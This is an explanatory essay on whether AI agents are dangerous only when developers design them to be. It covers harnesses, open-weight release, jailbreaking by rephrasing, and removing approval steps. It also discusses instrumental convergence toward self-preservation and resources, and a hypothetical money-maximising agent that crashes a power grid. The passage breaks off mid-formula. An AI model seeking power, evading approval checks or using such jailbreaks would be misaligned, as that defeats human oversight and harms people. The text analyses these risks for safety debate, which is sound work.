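# The argument that AI agents are dangerous only if developers design them to be

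## What the argument says and what an AI agent is made of

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps, by taking actions and seeing their results. Many reassurances about advanced AI depend on this difference. Since at least 2012, researchers, executives and commentators have offered versions of the argument that a model is a tool that does nothing until a person uses it, and that a system that acts dangerously in the world would exist only if someone made the effort to build one.

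The argument's central claim, the deliberate-design premise, is that dangerous agency appears only if a model's developer (the organisation that trains the model) builds it in on purpose. Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals, plans and acts without a person directing each step.

### The argument as premises

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. An AI system is seriously dangerous only if it has agency.
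2. A system has agency only if someone builds it.
3. Developers will not build dangerous agency, or others can stop them.
4. So the danger is avoidable.

Premise 1 has decent support. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviews agent products and the research on them, and concludes that risks to people grow as users cede more control to the system. One reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred experts, is that people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm when a system acts autonomously. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model on its own can affect the world only through what people do with its text. An agent, by contrast, may run commands, send emails or spend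 money.

As worded, though, Premise 1 is too strong. The same *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. In that case, the agency comes from the person using the model. Premise 1 is defensible if it covers only harm that the system itself carries out.

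Premise 3 joins a prediction about what developers want to a claim about what others can prevent. Mitchell and colleagues' recommendation, that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, leans on both: it asks for restraint, and it can work only on people whom the request (or a law behind it) can reach. Whether those people are the ones who matter depends on premise 2, and "someone builds it" has three readings:

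- The developer designed the agency. This is the deliberate-design premise.
- Somebody designed the agency, perhaps a company, hobbyist or criminal who got hold of the model after its training (the assembly reading).
- Somebody designed the danger, meaning that a person wanted the system to do harm (the intended-harm reading).

The assembly reading is the easiest to accept, since a program that runs a model in a loop has to be created. One can still object that training can produce goal-directed behaviour nobody asked for. The intended-harm reading does not account for ordinary accidents. If a bookkeeping agent wipes the ledger, its developer made it an agent on purpose but did not design the loss. Still, the conclusion needs the deliberate-design premise, because premise 3 is only about developers. Anyone who accepts only the assembly reading has to replace premise 3 with a much stronger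 claim, either that no one anywhere will build a dangerous agent or that someone can stop all of them.

People can easily slide from one reading of the argument to another without noticing. For example, someone might reason that a chatbot can't act unless somebody deliberately writes a loop, connects it to a command line and gives it a password. They might then conclude that there won't be a dangerous agent because the laboratories don't want to build one. That conclusion assumes, without justification, that only the laboratories would write the loop.

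The word "developer" makes the slide easier. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy can be "a deliberate design decision made by agent developers", separate from how capable the agent is. By "agent developer" they mean whoever puts the system together, who need not have trained a model. Without the word "agent", their sentence would be close to the deliberate-design premise, which they do not assert.

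### The parts and who supplies them

Definitions of an AI agent vary, and the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* sets out to compare them. A typical definition, from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is a system that can make plans, adapt over many uncertain steps and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight". Engineers use a simpler formula, which *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives as agent = model + harness. The harness (also called a scaffold) is all the code, configuration and execution logic that isn't the model.

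The formula makes sense because a model does so little alone. *Phronix* (2026) explains that a model is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the caller sends it again. It also can't do anything except emit text, so something outside the model has to provide both continuity and action.

Three kinds of party can supply the parts of an AI agent. The developer trains the model. A framework author publishes a reusable harness and need not train any model. The operator starts the agent and gives it a goal and permissions.

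| Part | What it does | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the next step, or a final answer, from the text it receives | Developer; the operator chooses among models |
| Goal | States the task, usually in ordinary language | Operator |
| Loop | Calls the model repeatedly and feeds back the results | Framework author, developer, or an operator who writes one |
| Tools | Carry out actions the model asks for, through a browser or command line for instance | Any of the three |
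| Memory | Stores notes and shows them to the model in later steps or sessions | Framework author writes the mechanism; notes build up as the operator's agent runs |
| Permissions | Settle which actions run, which wait for approval and which never run | Framework author sets defaults; operator changes them |

("Tool" has an unhelpful second meaning. In the 2012 debate it meant an AI that only gives answers. In an agent it means a program the model can call.)

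One organisation can fill all three roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models, publishes a harness called Claude Code and runs agents on its own premises. The roles can also easily be split between organisations. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which has an open-source harness. An operator can change the address to which Codex sends its requests and so use any compatible model service. The harness provides a command-line tool, OpenAI's model service offers web search, and the user can connect more tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside data and programs. Permissions also come from more than one source. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but tools that the user adds "are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails".

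Harnesses often seem to come from developers other than the leading laboratories. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report (Liu, 2026), lists fourteen well-known systems, ten of them under open-source licences. (Liu counts Codex as closed, so the true figure is arguably eleven.) Liu divides an agent into eight layers, one of which is the model. The others control things like what goes into the model's context, which tools it can use, when a proposed action is carried out, and what state survives an interruption.

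Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives four requirements for a harness: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what the model sees, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Neither fine-tuning (further training of the model) nor any particular model is required. The fourth requirement suits an engineer who wants a dependable product, but it is less suited to thinking about danger, because a loop with tools and no controls still acts even though it does not meet Macedo's definition of a harness.

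The model is still an important part of an agent, but its training only partly determines how the agent behaves. Anthropic, itself a developer, concedes this in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, which says that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, harness, tools and environment together, and that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

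### Open-weight models, hosted models and safeguards

How much a developer can still do after training depends on how it releases the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and then run and alter the model. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and people reach it through an account or key.

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use: refusals that the developer trains into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks don't take much skill. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

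With a hosted model, all four kinds of safeguard can operate at once, and an agent gives them a lot of information to use. Codex sends the accumulated conversation with each request, so the provider's computers process the goal, the model's earlier steps and the results of its actions on every pass through the loop. The provider doesn't necessarily keep this data, and Bolin notes that some customers have opted for OpenAI to retain none of theirs. If the provider closes the account, the agent stops at its next call to the model.

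Someone who downloads a model gets its trained refusals but not the provider's filters, monitoring and bans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers cannot recall open weights after release, and that users can remove the safeguards on open-weight models more easily. The *Singapore Consensus* rates careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard hardest to remove afterwards, because it keeps dangerous material from the model. Filtering gives developers real control over what a model learns, but it doesn't stop someone from running the model in a loop as an agent.

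### Ten lines that tidy a folder

The following pseudocode describes a small agent that sorts a Downloads folder. Lines marked P are plain program code that requires neither the model nor access to its training. The line marked M calls a finished model but doesn't require access to its training.

```
P   1   goal  = "Sort the files in Downloads by type. Delete nothing."
P   2   tools = [list_files, make_folder, move_file]
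P   3   notes = read("notes.txt")
P   4   text  = goal + descriptions of tools + notes
P   5   repeat up to 50 times:
M   6       reply = model(text)
P   7       if reply requests no tool: add it to notes.txt, show it, stop
P   8       if tool is not in tools, or user says no: result = "not allowed"
P   9       otherwise: result = run(tool as requested)
P  10       text = text + reply + result
```

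Suppose the folder holds an invoice, a beach photo, the minutes of a meeting and a screenshot, and the notes from an earlier session record that the user wants screenshots left alone. On the first pass, the model receives the goal, the three tool descriptions and the notes, and requests `list_files`. The harness checks the request at line 8, runs it at line 9 and adds the four file names to the text. On the second pass, the model receives the same text plus the file names, and requests a folder for documents. It requests a folder for pictures on the third pass and moves one file on each of the next three. On the seventh pass, the model requests no tool and reports that the files are in order, so line 7 ends the run.

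Bolin describes the same cycle in Codex, where a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness loop with six phases, one of which checks whether the accumulated text is growing too long for the model and compresses it if so. The ten lines omit this phase and little else, but without it the folder agent would fail on a large enough folder.

An operator can change what kind of agent the folder agent is by editing the lines marked P. Liu observes that a harness permits endless loops if it has no limit on iterations (line 5) and destructive actions if it has no permission checks (line 8). Mitchell and colleagues sort agents into levels by how much of the program's course the model controls. The folder agent is at the second-highest level, where the model decides which step comes next and whether to continue. The top level, "fully autonomous", is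 for systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. The folder agent would reach that level if the operator added an unrestricted command line to line 2 and deleted line 8.

That result deserves somewhat less weight because the scale measures who controls the program's course, not how well the agent does anything. A feeble model could reach the top level and achieve nothing useful. Competence depends heavily on line 6. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, call a harness and scaffold "necessary but not sufficient" for a competent agent. They credit much of the skill of current agents to developers, who use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make models better at planning over many steps and using tools. A developer that does this deliberately builds much of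 what makes an agent like the folder agent work, even though it doesn't build the agent itself. A defender of the deliberate-design premise could fairly count that as designing the agency.

### Where the positions part

The deliberate-design premise therefore depends largely on how much assembly adds to an agent's power. If nearly all of that power comes through line 6, a developer that trains cautiously has limited what anyone can assemble later, and the premise is roughly right even though outsiders write the loops. If memory, tools and a better loop can make a model much more capable than its developer saw in testing, the premise is doubtful.

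Who assembles an agent is a separate question. Reid and colleagues say that "anyone can deploy agents", because the technical barrier is low. That establishes what people could do, but not whether outsiders, customers or the laboratories themselves built the agents that have caused harm.

Agents also differ in how much harm they can do. A bad folder agent loses its owner some files. A defender of the argument can accept that any number of such mishaps could happen and still hold that a catastrophe would require models, money and computing power that only a few developers have.

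The last disagreement is about who can intervene. According to Premise 3, that power lies with developers and those who regulate them. The *Singapore Consensus* finds that responsibility for managing agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and holds that no single actor can make agents trustworthy. Even so, a provider that hosts an agent's model has power over the agent that the developer of a free harness lacks, because the provider can cut off access to the model.

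## The case that dangerous agency has to be designed in

The argument's best-known defenders give four different reasons for thinking that someone would have to design dangerous agency into AI. Some hold that intelligence brings no motives of its own, and others that very capable systems don't have to be agents. A third reason is that developers will decline to build anything unsafe, and a fourth is that designers choose how much autonomy a system has. These reasons depend to different degrees on what developers do.

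### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a machine would want to dominate only if a person gave it that desire. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, he observed that the most intelligent humans mostly aren't the ones who want to lead. He attributes the desire to dominate to evolution, which built it into social species with hierarchies. Orangutans, which are clever but not social, don't try to dominate anybody, and machines have no such evolutionary history. "We set their goals," LeCun told TIME in January 2024. He said that building in a drive to dominate would be "really stupid" and that nobody would buy the result.

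The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear domineering machines confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, and says the goal comes from somewhere else. He argues that human reasoning comes with rivalry because natural selection is competitive, but engineers don't need to build rivalry into an AI. Pinker also finds it implausible that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control of the world without testing it.

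LeCun's view that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate is plausible as psychology, but his interviewer at TIME pointed out that the people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun replied that he knows plenty of brilliant people, himself included, who have no wish to be anyone's boss. He is describing what intelligent minds are usually like, which becomes less reassuring as more people build agents. If a thousand people build agents and one tells an agent to seize whatever it can, it hardly matters that the other 999 agents are docile.

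### Capability without an agent

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking him to evaluate the Singularity Institute. The institute worked on making a future superhuman AI "Friendly", meaning that its goals would fit with what humans want. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had overlooked a safer possibility, which he called tool AI.

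Karnofsky's example is Google Maps. The program scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. The program has no motive to trick anyone. As Karnofsky describes them, tools and agents both start by calculating which action scores best on some measure. A tool then explains the calculation to the user, while an agent carries the action out. He argued that nearly all existing software keeps the calculation separate from the step that follows, so a programmer can choose the tool's version. Even Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, could have displayed its top candidate answers with their scores.

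Karnofsky took up three replies that people had made to him:

- A tool may need to go out and collect data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool can treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more.
- AI might become powerful by rewriting its own code, and so turn into an agent. He answered that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool.
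- People might build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals do. Here he didn't say that they wouldn't. He said that the remedy would be security measures "aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs".

That last answer fits the assembly reading better than the deliberate-design premise. In Karnofsky's terms, line 9 of the folder agent, which runs whatever tool the model has requested, is the "execute" step. Without it, the program would only print a suggestion to move the invoice to Documents, and would be a tool in his sense. Karnofsky offered the separation between calculating and executing as a reason for optimism, because it lets a programmer leave out the second step. But it also lets a different programmer add that step later without changing the model.

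Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he renamed the proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles" (an oracle is an AI that answers questions). Karnofsky had already rejected that label, because the oracles he had read about were confined agents with their own goals. The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that competition would favour agents over tools in any case.

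Eric Drexler extended the idea from one program to a whole economy of them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes "comprehensive AI services", an expanding set of systems that each perform limited tasks, including the development of new services. AI research consists of tasks that AI systems can take over gradually, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single agent that rewrites itself. Drexler's model of a safe service is translation. A translation system might use superhuman knowledge of chemistry and history, but its job is still to turn one text into another, and developers who train it for quality and efficiency will remove computation that serves any other purpose. Drexler concludes that a general autonomous agent would add little, since services could already do what people wanted it for.

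Language models have weakened part of this argument. A single model can now translate, write code and draft plans, so developers can build a broadly capable agent from one general model and a short loop of code rather than many specialised parts.

Drexler warns that people could use AI services to create dangerous agents, that the services could empower bad actors, and that services linked together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also sees "no bright line between agents and non-agents". He writes that self-modifying agents "lose their instrumental value even as their implementation becomes more accessible". Fewer people would then have a good reason to build one, but more people would be able to, including some who are less careful than a sensible laboratory.

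### Autonomy as a setting

If capability doesn't bring agency with it, someone has to decide how much agency a system gets. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, is about that decision. It defines five levels of autonomy by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the lowest level, the operator directs the work closely and the agent helps on request. ("Operator" has a broader meaning elsewhere in this report.) An approver steps in when the agent needs consent for something consequential, and an observer only watches.

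The folder agent is close to the approver level because line 8 lets the user refuse an action. Deleting that check turns the user into an observer without changing the model on line 6. This is good evidence for Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is separate from capability. It also shows that whoever can edit line 8 makes the design decision.

Feng and colleagues suggest autonomy certificates as one use for their levels, so that others can know how independently an agent is meant to operate. Certificates could work well for a company that wants its customers' trust, but they would do little about an agent that nobody submitted for certification, or one whose owner removed the approval step afterwards. This version of the argument is probably the best description of how engineers build agents, but it is also the least reassuring, because it leaves open who will choose an agent's level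 of autonomy.

### Control as a means to other ends

Critics of LeCun and Pinker usually grant that machines have no urge to dominate, but object that a capable planner might still seek control because control is useful for almost any goal. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, saying in conversation around 1990 that a system whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in *Superintelligence* (2014) as the thesis of instrumental convergence. He listed five things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals: continuing to exist, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources.

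Drexler gives a more down-to-earth case, in which someone connects a system trained by reinforcement learning to the internet and gives it the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could make money by betting that a company's share price will fall, then manipulating the news or crashing a power grid to bring the price down. The harm would follow from an ordinary commercial objective and a search for ways to meet it, without anyone having programmed a desire for power.

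Saying that people set AI systems' goals is not enough to answer the objection, because a system given a harmless-sounding goal can still pursue it by dangerous means. Drexler's better answer is that Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals but not all of them, and that the ones it covers are about the future and have no natural end. A system that has to translate a sentence gains nothing from preserving itself or buying more computers. Drexler thinks that most practical tasks are limited in scope and duration, or that people can make them so, and that even a superintelligent system could perform such tasks.

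This seems right but incomplete. The answer depends on the goal, and when an agent is assembled from a finished model, the operator writes the goal. An operator can type an open-ended goal, such as "Make as much money as you can", as easily as a bounded one, such as "Sort the files in Downloads by type". Drexler himself identifies people who build money-maximisers as a particularly difficult problem.

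### LeCun's answer: objective-driven AI

LeCun would deal with dangerous means by restricting the plans that a system can choose. He told TIME in 2023 that engineers could hard-wire objectives so that a system, "by construction", can't produce an output that breaches its guardrails. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, sets out the design:

1. A perception module turns what the system senses, together with relevant memories, into an abstract description of the current state of the world.
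2. The system considers a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
3. A task objective measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal.
4. Guardrail objectives, which LeCun calls immutable, add a cost if any predicted state along the way is unsafe.
5. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

In symbols, if s₀ is the current state, a₀ to a_{T−1} are the actions and f is the world model, the system chooses the actions that minimise

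```
C_task(s_T) + C_guard(s_1) + C_guard(s_2) + ... + C_guard(s_T)

where s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)
```

LeCun points out that this is model predictive control, an established engineering method. He wants to add a world model that the system learns for itself, largely from video and other sensory data. Because no model can predict everything, the design includes extra variables for what is unknown, and the system can plan for the average case or the worst case.

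Longer plans need several levels, and guardrails apply at every level. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level's goal is to reduce the distance to Paris, and its plan starts with getting to the airport. That step becomes the goal for the level below, where the plan is to go down to the street and find a taxi. Questions such as which airline to fly with belong at the top, and questions about traffic or whether to hail or call a taxi belong further down.

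The folder agent's task shows what the guardrails add. Suppose the task cost is the number of files still unsorted, which starts at three because the user wants the screenshot left alone, and the guardrail cost is 1,000 for each file lost. Doing nothing has a total cost of 3, and moving the three files into folders has a total cost of 0. Deleting them also brings the task cost to 0, but the guardrail adds 3,000. Without the guardrail, deleting and moving would tie, and a planner with a slight preference for shorter plans would delete all three files.

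This is an improvement on hoping that a model has picked up good behaviour in training, but it has two technical weaknesses. First, the guardrails apply to predicted states, so they are only as good as the world model. If Documents already contains a file called "invoice" and the world model doesn't predict that the new file will overwrite it, the guardrail cost will be 0 and the old invoice will be lost. Second, a larger term in the objective can outweigh a finite guardrail cost. A planner that assigned a value of 10,000 to a sorted folder would choose a plan that lost a few files if that was the only way to sort it. To make a breach impossible "by construction", the guardrail would have to be an absolute constraint, and someone would have to write down correctly what it forbids. LeCun thinks this is manageable, and told TIME it is somewhat like designing laws for people.

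### Whom the guardrails bind

Even flawless guardrails would work only if developers adopt the architecture and operators don't modify it. The guardrail terms can be "immutable" in the sense that the planner has no action that alters them, but a person with the source code could still delete them.

The agents that people run now don't have this architecture anyway. They are language models in loops, and LeCun has been scathing about language models for years. The LeCun lecture called them "not controllable", and gave a short calculation to show why they go wrong. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

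```
P(correct) = (1 - e)^n
```

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, the chance of an answer with no errors is about 37 per cent for 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. The formula treats each error as independent and permanent. But an agent's errors need not be permanent, because a failed command returns an error message and the model can try something else. The lecture also said that language models are not good for using tools, such as search engines and databases, but Codex shows that this no longer holds.

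LeCun's more recent statements repeat the diagnosis but acknowledge that some systems built around a model do a limited form of search. In January 2026, he told the *New York Times* that the industry's focus on language models was heading for a "dead end", according to NYU's summary, *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that this is because a pure language model produces its answer piece by piece, without searching for the best one. He accepts that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to select among them, which he calls a very primitive form of search. He still wants a system that predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan.

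LeCun thinks future AI will be safe because it will have an architecture that current agents lack. His reason for not fearing current agents is that language models are too limited to be dangerous, which is a claim about their capability rather than anyone's design choices. Neither reason would apply to a language-model agent whose harness made up for those limits.

In the longer term, he expects AI to work like a staff of diligent research assistants, possibly cleverer than the scientists they work for. "We will still be their boss," he tells Manyika. That may be true, but a boss with a loyal and brilliant staff can do a great deal of harm deliberately and some through carelessness.

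### "You just don't build it"

LeCun gave the bluntest version of the argument at a press event in Paris in June 2023. He said that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). This is sound advice for a developer with a dangerous prototype, provided the developer discovers the danger in time and would rather stop than carry on.

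LeCun supported this argument by comparing AI to jet engines. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because turbojets didn't exist yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. When he used the comparison with TIME, the magazine added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error. The comparison also assumes that agents have the same kind of builder as jet engines. He told the magazine that designing a reliable turbojet takes "real talent and real expertise", and the few organisations that can do it have strong reasons to care whether it explodes. But one person can put an agent together in an afternoon from a model that someone else trained.

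A more basic difficulty is that, when many people are building AI, the existence of a safe design doesn't prevent someone from choosing a dangerous one. LeCun told TIME in 2024 that there are millions of ways to build bad or dangerous AI, and that what matters is "whether there is a way that it will go right". That is the right question for a single engineering team, which needs only one good design. But "you just don't build it" would have to apply to everyone, and LeCun proposes nothing to make everyone comply. Taylor writes that at the Paris event LeCun rejected regulation meant to stall AI development and said it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key".

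The off switch has the same limitation, because whoever runs the computers controls it. With an open-weight model, that may be the person who wanted the dangerous agent.

### Open release and the defenders

LeCun has also done as much as anyone to increase the number of people who could build AI agents. Under his scientific leadership, Meta released the weights of its Llama models, and he has defended the policy ever since. His main reason is political. He told TIME that if AI assistants are going to supply most of what people read and learn, a few companies on the West Coast of the United States should not control them. In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else".

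He doesn't deny that some people will misuse open models. When TIME asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate programmed that goal into an AI, he replied, "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He said badly behaved systems might arise "either by bad design or deliberately", and smarter, good ones would take them down, as police and armies do with people. He argues that the good ones would be smarter because openness speeds up progress, and fast progress keeps society ahead of those who would misuse it.

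This argument has some merit, because defenders outnumber attackers, and open models let a small hospital or a university check its own systems without a large laboratory's permission. But attackers get a published model on the same day as defenders, so the defenders' lead would have to come from something else, such as more computing power, better harnesses, or a stronger model that its developer has not released. Relying on unreleased models would weaken the case for openness. The interviewer also raised the possibility that attacking might be easier than defending. LeCun answered that current models weren't smart enough to help, citing a RAND Corporation report that, by his account, found they made it no easier to plan a biological attack. He added that future systems "are a different story", and the safeguards against weapon-making that developers added in 2025 suggest that such systems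 have begun to arrive.

Drexler also puts some of his hopes in defence. He thinks the world could live with hostile superintelligent agents if people had first used advanced AI services to build strong defences. LeCun's contest between good and bad AI does not include such a period of preparation, and open release tends to shorten any that exists.

LeCun has since allowed that openness might have limits. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that one could set a higher bar for publishing research for safety or geopolitical reasons, though this would slow progress. His case for defenders differs from the claim that AI agents are dangerous only if developers design them to be. It assumes that other people will build dangerous systems, and relies on the defenders to win.

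What each version needs from the builder is as follows:

| Version | What it must assume about the builder | Who falls outside the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational: intelligence brings no wish to dominate | Everyone who sets a goal avoids both a drive for power and open-ended goals that reward seeking it, or works within guardrails that hold | An operator who tells an agent to make as much money as possible |
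| Architectural: great capability doesn't require a unified agent | Whoever can obtain a capable tool or service is content to use it as one | Anyone who adds a loop that carries out the model's suggestions |
| Prudential: "you just don't build it" | Every possible builder notices the danger in time and prefers to stop | A builder who is reckless, malicious or in a race, or who doesn't test |
| Design-choice: autonomy is separate from capability | The person who chooses the level of autonomy is careful, and later users keep to it | A user who removes the approval step from someone else's harness |

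## The case that someone outside the laboratories will assemble it

Karnofsky's tool AI stays a tool only while everyone who has it is content to use it as one. Gwern Branwen expects that many people won't be. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons: agents are worth more because they act, and they learn better because they choose their own data and computations. (The title is figurative, and it is mostly the users who do the wanting.)

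### What people will pay for

Branwen points out that people want good directions from Google Maps only as a way to reach their destination, and that they would prefer not to drive there themselves.

Requiring a person to approve every step also limits how fast the work can go. Branwen applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: if one step takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. If a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed. Suppose the folder agent's model takes two seconds to propose a move and the user takes eight to approve it. An infinitely fast model would cut the time per file from ten seconds to eight, but removing the approval step would cut it to two. Removing that step therefore becomes more tempting as models get faster.

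Sometimes the person also makes the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders, but from about 2007 the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks there will always be commercial pressure to adopt them.

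That prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the laboratories are now trying to turn their AIs into agents because users want agents and investors are excited about them.

### Learning by choosing

Branwen's second reason is that a program can learn from fewer examples if it chooses them itself. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a glue fails, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within one degree. If it is given test results from random temperatures, it will need about a hundred of them. If it can choose each test, it can repeatedly test the midpoint and discard half of the range, and it will need only seven. For simple problems like this, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Branwen finds the same advantage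 in many parts of machine learning. The Go program AlphaGo started by learning to predict human moves, which is a tool's job, and became superhuman only after it had played against itself.

Branwen also has a short proof that an agent can't do worse than a tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it should match any tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and the first agents the public tried plainly hadn't.

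Most of this learning happens during training, in the laboratory. An operator who downloads a finished model doesn't choose its training data or have it play millions of games against itself. The learning argument therefore gives developers a reason to build agents, which counts against LeCun's "you just don't build it", but it mostly doesn't apply to outsiders. The economic argument applies to anyone with a task to finish. A few of the learning advantages are still available after training, because a harness can let an agent decide what to look up, when to consult its notes and how long to keep working.

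### Telling a tool to carry on

Seth Herd, who writes about keeping AI systems' goals in line with what people want, made a simpler claim in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (April 2023). He argued that a capable enough language model becomes an agent when a program keeps prompting it to continue towards a goal. The program has the model break the goal into subtasks, work on them, check its progress and decide what to do next. Herd thought this would give the model abilities that people have and it lacks on its own, such as controlling its attention and remembering what has already happened.

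Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. People write a great deal about pursuing goals, so a model that predicts their writing well can also produce a plausible next step towards a goal. Repeated asking can then be enough, because the loop turns each prediction into an action and gives the model the result.

*Tools want to become agents* makes the older and stranger argument that a smart enough tool, asked for the best plan to achieve almost any goal, would answer "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". One reader objected that Google Maps, asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give you the route to Timbuktu. Nobody needs to settle this, because people had the idea before any tool suggested it. In 2023 an investor had GPT-4 write the program that turned GPT-4 into an agent.

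In November 2025, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog, called a simple agent loop "the new 'hello world' of AI engineering". "Hello world" is the first program beginners write in a new programming language.

### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks that this way of talking overstates the importance of agency. His post *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) compares a language model to a forklift. Barak is far weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can walk 24 metres carrying a 300-kilogram yoke, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. The strength belongs to the combination of driver and machine. In the same way, a person or an AI agent can use the intelligence of a model that only predicts text and is not an agent itself.

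Barak disagrees with Branwen about where the intelligence comes from. In the comments under his post, he estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation for models like GPT-3.5 went into prediction, and he described whatever turned the predictor into a useful chatbot as a light adapter on top. He argued that prediction scales better because the text already exists, whereas a developer can't run trillions of training steps if the model has to act and wait for a reward at each one. Barak therefore sees agents as one specialised use of an intelligence that prediction supplies. He doesn't deny that people will build them or that they will be useful.

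This is a good objection to Branwen's learning argument, but it makes assembly by outsiders more likely. If nearly all the cost of an agent goes into a model that many people can share, anyone with access to the model avoids that cost. Barak himself draws a similar conclusion. He expects many agents with competing objectives rather than a single dominant one, and adds that this might not be any safer.

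Barak's 99.9 per cent figure is also out of date. *METR Time Horizons* forecast in early 2026 that reinforcement learning would take up a sizeable fraction of spending on computation in 2026 or 2027. Since developers use reinforcement learning to teach planning and tool use, they contribute more to an agent's competence than that figure implies. But outsiders still get those skills with the same download or account.

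### Many hands

If assembly is easy, the number of people who could do it starts to matter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* made the point in April 2023: once someone builds AIs that can cause severe harm, "it only takes one person to ask it to cause that harm". The simplest way to put this into numbers is to suppose that n operators each build a dangerous agent with probability p, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so is

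```
P(at least one) = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

With p = 1 in 100,000 and n = 100,000, this is about 63 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured p. Under this formula, if every operator becomes ten times as careful while the number of operators grows tenfold, the chance hardly changes.

The assumption that operators act independently is doubtful, because those who use the same model share its safeguards and weaknesses. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) tested open-source agent frameworks, including TaskWeaver and MetaGPT, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some tasks failed because the model produced a valid plan and then stopped when the model's built-in safety constraints ruled out web scraping. Such a refusal, if it holds, restricts everyone who uses the model, but a jailbreak found by one person can also be used by everyone else.

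To see how much this matters, suppose there is a probability q of one in ten that the shared model has a weakness that makes a dangerous agent possible. If it has none, nobody succeeds. If it has one, each operator builds a dangerous agent with probability 1 in 10,000, so that the average is still 1 in 100,000. The formula becomes

```
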